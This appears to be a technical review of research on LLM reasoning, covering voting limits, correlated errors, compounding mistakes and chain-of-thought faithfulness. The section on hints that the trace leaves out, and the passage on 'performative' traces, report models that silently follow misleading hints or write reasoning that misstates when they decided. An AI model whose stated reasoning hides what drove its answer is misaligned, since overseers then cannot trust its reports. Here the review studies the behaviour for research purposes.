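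Suppose the correct answer to a question has probability 0.4, one wrong answer has probability 0.5, and answers too rare to repeat share the remaining 0.1. The table compares this question with one whose wrong answers are all too rare to repeat.

| Samples | Vote correct, one common wrong answer | Vote correct, scattered wrong answers | At least one sample correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
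| 11 | 36% | 97% | 99.6% |
| 101 | 14% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1,001 | 0.04% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Single samples are equally accurate on both questions, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether voting will help. Answer-level sharpening also hurts on the first question. Sequence-level sharpening, which penalizes answers with many traces, could help or hurt there.

Bay and Yearick measured the limit using an existing set of 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at each MATH500 problem. Single answers were right about 27% of the time. The vote reached 45% with about 64 samples and hardly changed with more, although 88% of the problems had at least one correct attempt. More than half of the attempts were correct on only 20% of the problems. So more than half of the vote's correct answers won only because the wrong answers were scattered.

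Voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna compared votes among 64 samples with single samples on GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, but overall accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because the gains on individual questions can be larger than the losses. If the most probable answer is wrong, the correct one has a probability below 0.5, so voting can lower accuracy by at most 50 points. If the correct answer is the most probable of four options, its probability may be just above 0.25, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. The largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

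Newer reasoning models are more accurate but face the same limit. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 questions from recent mathematics competitions. A majority vote among 16 responses was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the responses in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect method of choosing among them would have fixed fewer than half of the errors.

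They then drew eight more responses and changed the answer if at least five of the eight agreed on a different one. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the answer, but using a different source of answers helped. Having the model write programs and running them corrected 2.8 errors per 100 cases and introduced 0.7. Responses from a more accurate model corrected 9.0 per 100, but combining the two models did no better than using the more accurate one alone.

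### What correlation between samples means

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, calculate that 32 votes are worth only about two independent ones. They use a formula from survey research,

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)c},$$

where $K$ is the number of samples per question and $c$ is the correlation in correctness between two samples. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, $c$ is 0.59, so 32 samples count as 1.7. For the three models they tested this way, the figure was between 1.7 and 2.1.

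The traces are correlated because problems differ in difficulty, not because the traces influence one another. Suppose a model always solves one problem and never solves another. If one sample is correct, the next sample for the same problem will be correct too, so $c$ is 1 even if the program draws every sample independently. When Bay and Yearick compared repeated sessions on the same problems, the correlation that remained within a problem was about 0.0007.

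These results are compatible with independent draws from $p(z, a \mid x)$, but they count against a simpler model in which every question has the same chance of a correct answer. Yu and colleagues found that single answers from Qwen2.5-7B were right 79% of the time. If that were the chance on every question, a majority of 32 samples would almost always be correct, but the actual figure was 81.9%. A model that lets the chance vary between questions came within 1.5 points of the observed accuracy for all three language models.

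### Wrong answers that recur

A fixed preference for a wrong answer is enough to produce a stable wrong consensus. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether anything else is needed to explain the agreement. For each question, they held four votes of 32 samples each, estimated the model's preferences from three of the votes, and predicted the agreement in the fourth by assuming that each sample was drawn independently from those preferences. For five open models on GPQA Diamond and AIME, this reproduced nearly all the agreement in votes that chose a wrong answer. The calculation doesn't explain why the model prefers the wrong answer.

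High agreement among samples does not guarantee a correct answer. In Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 answered each GPQA Diamond question 50 times. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the agreed answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. Asking the smaller GPT-4.1-mini to reason step by step lowered its error rate on high-agreement questions from 39% to 28%.

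Larger models don't necessarily make fewer of these errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while errors that appeared in every sample stayed about as common or increased slightly. Voting could therefore correct a smaller share of the errors that remained.

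Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of reasoning by turning the thinking mode of two Qwen3 models on and off, with the weights unchanged. If $n$ samples for a problem are wrong and $n_a$ of them give answer $a$, the chance that two wrong samples match is

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

The table gives the average of this chance in percent, using eight samples per problem.

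| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B: thinking off | Thinking on | Qwen3-32B: thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 38 | 51 | 30 | 49 |
| AIME | 14 | 26 | 10 | 19 |
| AMC | 22 | 25 | 16 | 59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 65 | 77 | 61 | 74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 60 | 75 | 59 | 77 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers to the same problem matched each other more often with thinking on. The model gets different problems wrong in the two modes, which could have distorted the result, but the pattern also held among problems with at least two errors in both modes, in all nine comparisons that had enough of them. Answer-level sharpening would predict this, since raising probabilities to a power concentrates wrong answers as well as right ones.

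Thinking also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The two effects roughly canceled on MATH500, where voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without thinking. Weighting the votes by confidence did not reliably beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

### Mistakes that models share

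Voting across models works less well when the models share misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined pairs of models on two large collections of multiple-choice results. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other, at least about twice the baseline. More accurate models agreed more on their errors.

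In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote scored lower partly because it gave weaker models equal weight.

Shared errors could come from similar training data or from tempting wrong options. They could also come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would then agree on an answer that the benchmark marks as wrong. These studies can't determine how much each cause contributes, but drawing more samples wouldn't remove any of them.

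### Bias and variance as reasoning gets longer

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the truth, and variance, which is how much individual answers differ from the average. One way to do this is to write each sampled answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. The average squared distance from the correct answer $a^\star$ is then

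$$\underbrace{\sum_a \big(m(a \mid x) - \mathbf{1}[a = a^\star]\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{1 - \sum_a m(a \mid x)^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

For the question where the correct answer has probability 0.4 and a wrong answer has 0.5, the squared bias is 0.61 and the variance is 0.59, so variance makes up 49% of the error. Averaging 32 samples cuts the variance to 0.02 but leaves the squared bias at 0.61. The total error falls by almost half, but the most probable answer is still wrong.

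The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They drew at least 30 samples per question and mainly used the KL divergence version of the decomposition, though squared distance gave similar results. On questions where the models reasoned longer, variance made up a larger share of the error.

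Such questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each GPQA question at the median length. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half, though accuracy was similar. In a separate test with 320 samples per question from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of samples averaged, while bias didn't change.

This seems to contradict Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, but the two studies measure different things. If a model is right half the time and gives the same wrong answer the other half, variance is 50% of its error even though its wrong answers always match. The comparisons also differ, because Althoubi switched reasoning on deliberately, whereas a trace that is unusually long for its question may be a sign that the model got stuck. Hägele and colleagues' results are closer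 to Althoubi's when they gave models a larger reasoning budget, since variance's share of the error then fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller share of variance on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share stayed level or rose with model size. More samples could therefore still help large models on hard questions if the correct answer is the most probable one.

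### Errors that lead to more errors

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake with probability $0.99^{100} = 0.37$. More generally, the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of success, this is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. The formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake and that a mistake doesn't make the next one more likely.

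*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested the second assumption with a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common words to integers. In every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B without thinking, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have an 86% chance.

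To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with versions that contained a chosen proportion of errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an update as correct if it followed from the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the history was perfect, so length alone caused some of the decline. It fell further as the proportion of errors in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters mostly overcame the problem of length but still made more errors when the history contained errors.

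Independent step errors can't explain this, because the chance of the next error would then be the same whatever the history contained. A latent-variable account can. Suppose that the hidden variable $r$ is the kind of source that produced the text, and that the model predicts what this source would write next:

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{history}) = \sum_r P(\text{error} \mid r)\, P(r \mid \text{history}).$$

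Suppose a careful source makes errors in 1% of steps and a careless one in 20%, with a 5% prior probability that the source is careless. The chance of an error on the first step is 2.0%. The chance of an error on the next step rises to 10.7% after one error and 19.1% after two in a row, but falls to 1.0% after 20 correct steps.

The latent variable here is the type of author, not the trace $z$, so it doesn't directly support the claim that reasoning is inference over traces. The result is closer to the theory of Hu, Zhang and colleagues, in which the examples in a prompt reveal the task. Sinha and colleagues make a similar connection to learning from context. The experiment can't distinguish inference about a source from a simpler tendency to copy earlier patterns.

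Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models toward success rather than likely continuations. That would count against sharpening as a full account of the training, since sharpening favors likely continuations, including likely mistakes. However, the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the context, and the new traces didn't refer back to earlier answers. Removing the history also reduced the problem for models without thinking, so the difference may come from the contents of the context rather than the training.

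This test also covers only one family of reasoning models. Because the errors were in previous turns, it doesn't show whether an early mistake in a long trace makes later mistakes in that trace more likely. Models can do much longer calculations when they reason. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which would require about 99.99% accuracy per step if errors were independent and never corrected.

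Some errors within a trace may come more from making too little use of earlier text than from imitating earlier mistakes. In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used attention and gradients to estimate how much each step influences later ones in several reasoning models. In traces that ended in wrong answers, the models' early layers concentrated on the current step and made little use of the question and earlier steps. An intervention that kept more attention on the earlier text and carried information forward between steps raised accuracy without retraining.

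### Same problem, different wording

If a model's answer changes when a question's wording, instructions or order of options changes but its content doesn't, that counts against the claim that the model infers the answer from the content of the problem. It doesn't refute the weaker, basic latent-variable description, because the altered question is a different $x$.

Sharpening can make this sensitivity to wording worse. Suppose a model gives answers A and B probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 under one wording and the reverse under another. Two samples agree about half the time, whether or not they come from the same wording. After answer-level sharpening with $\alpha = 16$, samples from the same wording agree 66% of the time, but samples from different wordings agree only 34% of the time. Sampling repeatedly from one wording would make the model look more reliable than it is.

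Yu and colleagues gave each of eight samples of the same question a different set of instructions, such as solving by algebra or by estimation. Across five models and 12 benchmarks, this lowered the correlation between samples in 55 of 60 combinations, by 16% on average. The instructions therefore affect which questions a model gets right. But average vote accuracy changed by less than two points in every subject area, so varying the instructions mostly replaced some errors with others.

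The data on GPT-4.1 also suggest that prompt wording matters. Zhang and colleagues found that fixed preferences explained only 59% to 78% of the agreement among GPT-4.1's wrong votes on AIME, but nearly all of it for the open models. The GPT-4.1 data had been collected for Ding's study by 53 students, who each used their own prompts. Letting preferences vary from run to run was more than enough to account for the difference. Since the open models were all run with a fixed procedure, we can't tell whether the prompts or the model caused it.

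Many errors persisted when the wording changed, so averaging over prompts would not fix them. On 28% of the GPQA questions in Ding's data, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tested the question, though each question had only two or three testers on average.

Reordering the options is a cleaner test because it doesn't change their wording. According to Althoubi, accuracy in Ding's study fell from 50% to 29% when the options were reordered. A preference for one letter would not explain such a large drop, because a random order should help a model with that preference as often as it hurts. The original order must have suited the model, perhaps by chance or because the model had seen the questions before. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options for 24 models and found a letter preference, but it came mostly from one small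 model, Llama-3.2-1B.

None of these experiments paraphrased the problems themselves. A direct test would draw many samples for each of several paraphrases and compare the answer marginals. Combining votes across paraphrases might help if the most probable answer changed from one to another, but if the same wrong answer were most probable for all of them, the combined vote would still select it.

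## Written reasoning that does not determine the answer

A model can write out its reasoning and still get its answer some other way. If the answer doesn't depend on the trace at all, $p(a \mid x, z)$ is the same for every $z$, and the latent-variable formulas still hold but are uninformative.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes three properties of a reasoning trace. A trace is sufficient if it determines the answer, necessary if changing it changes the answer, and complete if it captures everything in the prompt that affects the answer. It can have one of these properties without the others.

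### Changing a finished trace

The simplest experiment swaps the trace for another one and measures the effect on the answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) did this for 128 questions, using five traces of similar length that the model had written for other questions. On average, the original answer became less probable in every model tested, so the answer depends on more than the trace's length. But a trace about a different problem may mislead a model that could have answered from the question alone.

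Finished traces also tend to state the answer at the end. To measure how much this matters, Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, put errors into the last third of worked GSM8K solutions and asked models to answer each problem after reading the altered solution. The errors lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points when the solution ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", but by only 4 points, from 96% to 92%, when it had no such line.

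Garcia also attached wrong answer lines to correct solutions. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer 63% to 100% of the time, compared with 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and 1% for Qwen2.5-32B. Experiments that corrupt late steps may therefore measure where the answer appears rather than where the model computes it. These experiments also test how a model reads a solution, which may differ from how it writes one. When the models generated their own solutions, fewer than 5% of answers were settled early.

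In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had seven reasoning models read one another's traces. The models answered questions about how two sentences relate. 100 people had answered each question, often disagreeing. On one set of questions, the source of the trace explained 99.5% of the variance in accuracy, and the model reading it explained almost none. But the source explained only 4.3% when the models read half of each trace, and 65.2% when they read nine tenths. Much of the effect therefore probably comes from the conclusion at the end of the trace.

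An answer's plausibility can also override the written steps. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested GPT-4 on decoding text in which every letter was shifted by 13 places. After incorrect steps, the model still gave the correct answer 55% of the time if that answer was likely text, and 19% if it was unlikely. With a shift of four places, the figures were 34% and 1%.

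### Changing one step and letting the model continue

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The errors included changed numbers in mathematics and confident false statements in other subjects. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B-IT in percent, with BIG-Bench Hard abbreviated as BBH.

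| Benchmark | Accuracy before the change | Ignored the error | Corrected it openly | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BBH | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

Another language model labeled responses as ignoring or correcting the error, and its labels depended heavily on its instructions. Among responses that hadn't followed the error, the share labeled "ignored" ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of the instructions. This problem doesn't affect the last column.

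Errors in the reasoning trace caused more wrong answers on harder tasks. Within MMLU, where the question format and types of error were the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. Jia and Mu conclude that the trace has little effect on the answer in easy tasks but constrains it in hard ones.

The first half of that conclusion is too strong. After the altered step, the model writes new steps, and these may do the computation that leads to the answer. If someone changes "4 × 6 = 24" to "4 × 6 = 27" in the library question, the model may work out 24 again in the next line and then use it. The experiment shows that one faulty step rarely determines the answer to an easy problem, but the model may still need a trace to reach that answer.

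The type of error can matter as well as difficulty. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation they could explain to the task and 0.8% to the type of error. But on BBH's computational tasks, which include multistep arithmetic, false statements led to wrong answers 19% to 24% of the time, while changed numbers in multistep arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

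In another design, researchers add a misleading hint to the question, such as a professor's opinion, select the cases in which the model adopts the suggested answer, and check whether the trace mentions the hint. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen, Benton and colleagues found that reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 revealed their use of hints much more often than models without reasoning training, although the comparison used only one type of hint.

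*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open reasoning models followed a misleading hint on MMLU or GPQA. In 11.8% of them, neither the reasoning nor the final response acknowledged the hint. More than half of the final responses left the hint out, but in most of those cases the reasoning acknowledged it. The share of cases in which only the reasoning acknowledged the hint varied widely by model. It was 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

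A trace that omits a hint the model used is an incomplete explanation, but the model may still compute the answer through the trace. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

The library question shows the difference. Suppose a hint favors the wrong answer, 5, and raises its probability from 0.40 to 0.625. This could happen in two ways:

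- The hint makes the faulty trace C more likely, raising its probability from 0.40 to 0.70, and each trace leads to the same answers as before.
- The hint leaves the trace probabilities alone, but the probability of answering 5 after a sound trace rises from 0.10 to 0.475.

None of the traces mentions the hint in either case, so the usual test can't distinguish the two cases. A researcher could tell them apart by collecting traces written with the hint, then removing the hint before asking for the answer. The model would still answer 5 in 62.5% of cases if the hint worked through the traces, but the figure would fall back to 40% if the hint bypassed them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes a failure of the second type, in which the answer changes to match the hint while the trace stays nearly the same.

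### Following the answers as the trace unfolds

Gonzàlez i Català, Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, estimate how a model's likely answers change while it writes. As in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, they sample 16 continuations from regular points in each trace, but this time they track the full answer distribution

$$p_k(a) = p(a \mid x, z_{\le k}),$$

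the probability of each answer after $k$ tokens of the trace. They applied the method to 16 open models on GSM8K, ARC (science questions), SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) and MATH algebra.

Entropy alone would miss some of these changes. If a model moves from 90% on one answer and 10% on another to the reverse, its entropy is the same before and after. The full distribution shows which answer leads, so the researchers can distinguish correct traces in which the right answer led throughout from "rescues", in which it took the lead later. Models with similar accuracy had quite different proportions of the two.

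Those mixtures are partly a consequence of probability theory. The average of $p_{k+1}(a)$ over the possible next tokens equals $p_k(a)$. The average probability of the correct answer, taken across all the traces a model might write for a question, therefore stays at $m(a^\star \mid x)$ from the first token to the last. Suppose the correct answer has a marginal probability of 0.3 and a wrong one has 0.5. Then 30% of traces end correctly, but the correct answer can't have led throughout any of them, because the wrong one starts ahead. Two models with the same average accuracy can have different mixtures just because their accuracy varies differently across questions.

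Sampling noise also creates apparent changes. If the true probabilities of two answers stay at 0.6 and 0.4, and 16 continuations are sampled at each checkpoint, about 45% of pairs of successive checkpoints will still differ in which answer leads or whether the two tie. The timing of large changes is more informative. Once nearly all continuations give the same answer, the rest of that trace is unlikely to change it.

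Instruction-tuned models settled on an answer earlier than their base versions and switched answers less often. Even so, the shortest traces had low accuracy. The most accurate quarter of model-benchmark combinations averaged 240 tokens per trace and 78.8% accuracy, while the quarter with the shortest traces averaged 56 tokens and 18.6%.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used internal signals to estimate when nine models had committed to an answer. The estimate agreed with the visible text on only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the model had apparently committed to an answer, but the text continued as if the answer were still undecided. Mismatches tended to be more common where traces improved accuracy most, so a trace can help a model find the answer without reliably showing when the model found it.

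### Direct answers compared with the marginal

The most direct test of one latent-variable claim would take the same question and compare the model's answer probabilities without a trace to their average over many sampled traces. Such a comparison exists for the small Bayes-net models, but apparently none has been published for large language models. The trajectories don't provide one, because $p_0$ already averages over traces.

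Chen, Hu and colleagues recorded answer probabilities before reasoning and after a completed trace, but they don't describe averaging over many traces for each question. On one set of questions, reasoning raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 43.7% to 67.2% but lowered that of Seed-OSS-36B from 70.5% to 61.4%. Differences this large suggest that direct answers would often differ from the marginal over traces, and would sometimes be more accurate. Repeating the experiment with, say, 64 traces per question would allow the two to be compared.

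*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests the same law of probability on a different latent variable. The prompt might contain a news source's track record, and the latent variable is whether the source is careful. In separate conversations, Potash asks the model for the probability that a claim is true, the probability that the source is careful, and the probability that the claim is true if the source is careful and if it is careless. If the model gives 0.7 for the source being careful, 0.9 for the claim if the source is careful, and 0.5 for the claim if it is careless, its direct estimate for the claim should be $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78$.

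GPT-6.1 Sol missed this target by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed by 0.37 in log-odds, or about nine points for a probability near 50%. For Haiku, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, a substantial part of the inconsistency persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Larger inconsistencies were associated with less accurate answers in all seven models, but longer reasoning was not associated with greater consistency.

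These results show that some current models can combine probabilities over a hidden fact almost correctly. But the models reasoned before giving each probability, so the results don't show that a direct answer equals an average over traces.

### Shortcuts past the intermediate fact

A model can also answer a two-step question without working out the fact that connects the steps. It may have learned a direct association between the subject of the question and the answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models carry out multi-step reasoning, calls this a factual shortcut.

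According to the survey, Ju and colleagues (2024) traced some failures of knowledge editing to neurons that link the first and last entities directly. A model with these neurons may keep giving the old answer after someone edits the connecting fact. Yang and colleagues found the connecting entity in models' hidden states when the models combined the facts properly, but not on questions prone to shortcuts. Removing the shortcuts cut performance to nearly a third.

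Models also take shortcuts in arithmetic. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that models often treated operations as if their order didn't matter, which worked on problems with a fixed template but failed when the researchers shuffled the premises. Such shortcuts aren't necessarily permanent, since Guo and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning could move a model from guessing to retrieving the intermediate entities in sequence.

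Most of this evidence comes from models answering without written steps, so it doesn't show that models ignore the steps they do write. Jia and Mu cite Dutta and colleagues (2024), who found one pathway taking a shortcut while another followed the written procedure, with the two merging in later layers. In that case, the model might give the same answer with either pathway removed, and a test that deletes the trace would underestimate the trace's influence.

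### Is the reasoning in the hidden states?

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should by default look for reasoning in the network's hidden states, and treat the written trace as a partial view of it. Wang compares three hypotheses:

- Reasoning happens mainly through a sequence of hidden states, which the text reports only in part.
- Reasoning happens mainly through the content of the written steps.
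- The gains come mainly from extra computation, whatever form it takes.

Comparing results with and without a trace can't show whether gains come from the written steps, the hidden states or the extra computation, because a trace changes all three together. Wang proposes six conditions: an unchanged baseline, a change to the content of the written steps, text of the same length without the relevant content, a change to selected hidden states, an irrelevant change to hidden states that uses as much computation, and extra computation alone. Gains from relevant text but not from filler would support the written steps as the source, while gains from the targeted hidden-state change but not from the irrelevant one would support the hidden states. If extra computation alone recovered most of the gains, the content of the text and hidden states would matter less.

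Wang compared methods of each type at equal compute on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Hidden-state methods led by 1.9 points on grade-school mathematics, and written-trace methods led by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, which requires combining information from several documents. Methods that use more computation for sampling and search led by 3.4 points on MATH. No type led consistently on programming.

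These leads are weak evidence about how models normally reason, because they show which intervention improves accuracy most relative to the resources it uses. The HotpotQA setup also required the model to use a written plan to retrieve documents, so the text mattered by design. A more informative, direct test compared keeping the selected hidden states while corrupting the text with keeping the text while disabling those states. Keeping the hidden states gave accuracy 4.9 points higher on grade-school mathematics but 1.9 points lower on HotpotQA.

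Even if Wang is right, the latent-variable formula still holds, because the tokens of the question and the trace determine the network's hidden states, and the network uses those states to calculate $p(a \mid x, z)$. The dispute is about whether the meaning of the words in the trace affects that calculation. Wang cites an experiment by Pfau and colleagues (2024) in which meaningless filler tokens preserved much of the benefit of extra steps on some tasks, so the meaning may not always matter.

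If a trace from one model helps another, that is good evidence that the words can matter, because the second model receives the text but none of the first model's hidden states. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) reports that insights in partial traces transfer even between very different models. For example, a problem about $n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)+1$ becomes easy for a reader who knows that the expression equals $(n^2+3n+1)^2$.

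A trace can thus be a working record without fully explaining the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal by Levy and colleagues (2025) to treat the trace as an "externalized computational state". It also cites work suggesting that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well, which fits Jia and Mu's finding that errors in a trace do more damage on harder tasks.

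### Readable patterns in hidden states

Hidden states can be as misleading as written reasoning. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* tests claims about COCONUT and CODI, which replace written steps with vectors. Earlier researchers had found that COCONUT's vectors seemed to represent several paths through a graph at once and then narrow them down, as in a systematic search. A control model showed the same pattern, even though it used fixed learned tokens instead of vectors that feed into one another. The pattern therefore can't be evidence that the feedback performs a search.

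The researchers then removed the latent thoughts from the trained models. The table gives accuracy in percent for versions of GPT-2 small.

| Model | Graph questions | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCONUT | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| COCONUT, altered training order | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

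COCONUT depended heavily on its latent thoughts for arithmetic but didn't need them for the graph questions, where they looked most like a search. The thoughts still had some influence on the graph questions, since strongly amplifying selected directions in COCONUT's vectors changed its answers far more often than amplifying random ones. A model can evidently use latent thoughts even when it could answer without them.

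These results are a reason not to rely on evidence that only shows an answer or intermediate result is present in the hidden states. Wang also treats such evidence as suggestive and gives more weight to interventions. But the models in the table are tiny by current standards and reason in vectors rather than words, so the results may not carry over to large models that write their steps.

Interventions can also confirm that hidden steps are real. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer transformer with CODI's method on the rule

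$$s_t = s_{t-1}\, x_t + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

On two-step problems, researchers could read the intermediate value from the latent thoughts. They then corrupted an input needed to compute that value. Accuracy returned to 100% when they replaced the internal state at the start of the latent thoughts with the state from an uncorrupted run, so the model was using the information stored there.

With four or more steps, they could usually find only the last one or two intermediate values. The model may not need a full record of the earlier steps, because the arithmetic can erase information. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50, for example, erases everything about the previous value except its remainder after division by 5. When the modulus was prime, so that only multiplying by zero erased information, the intermediate values became hard or impossible to find, and accuracy fell.
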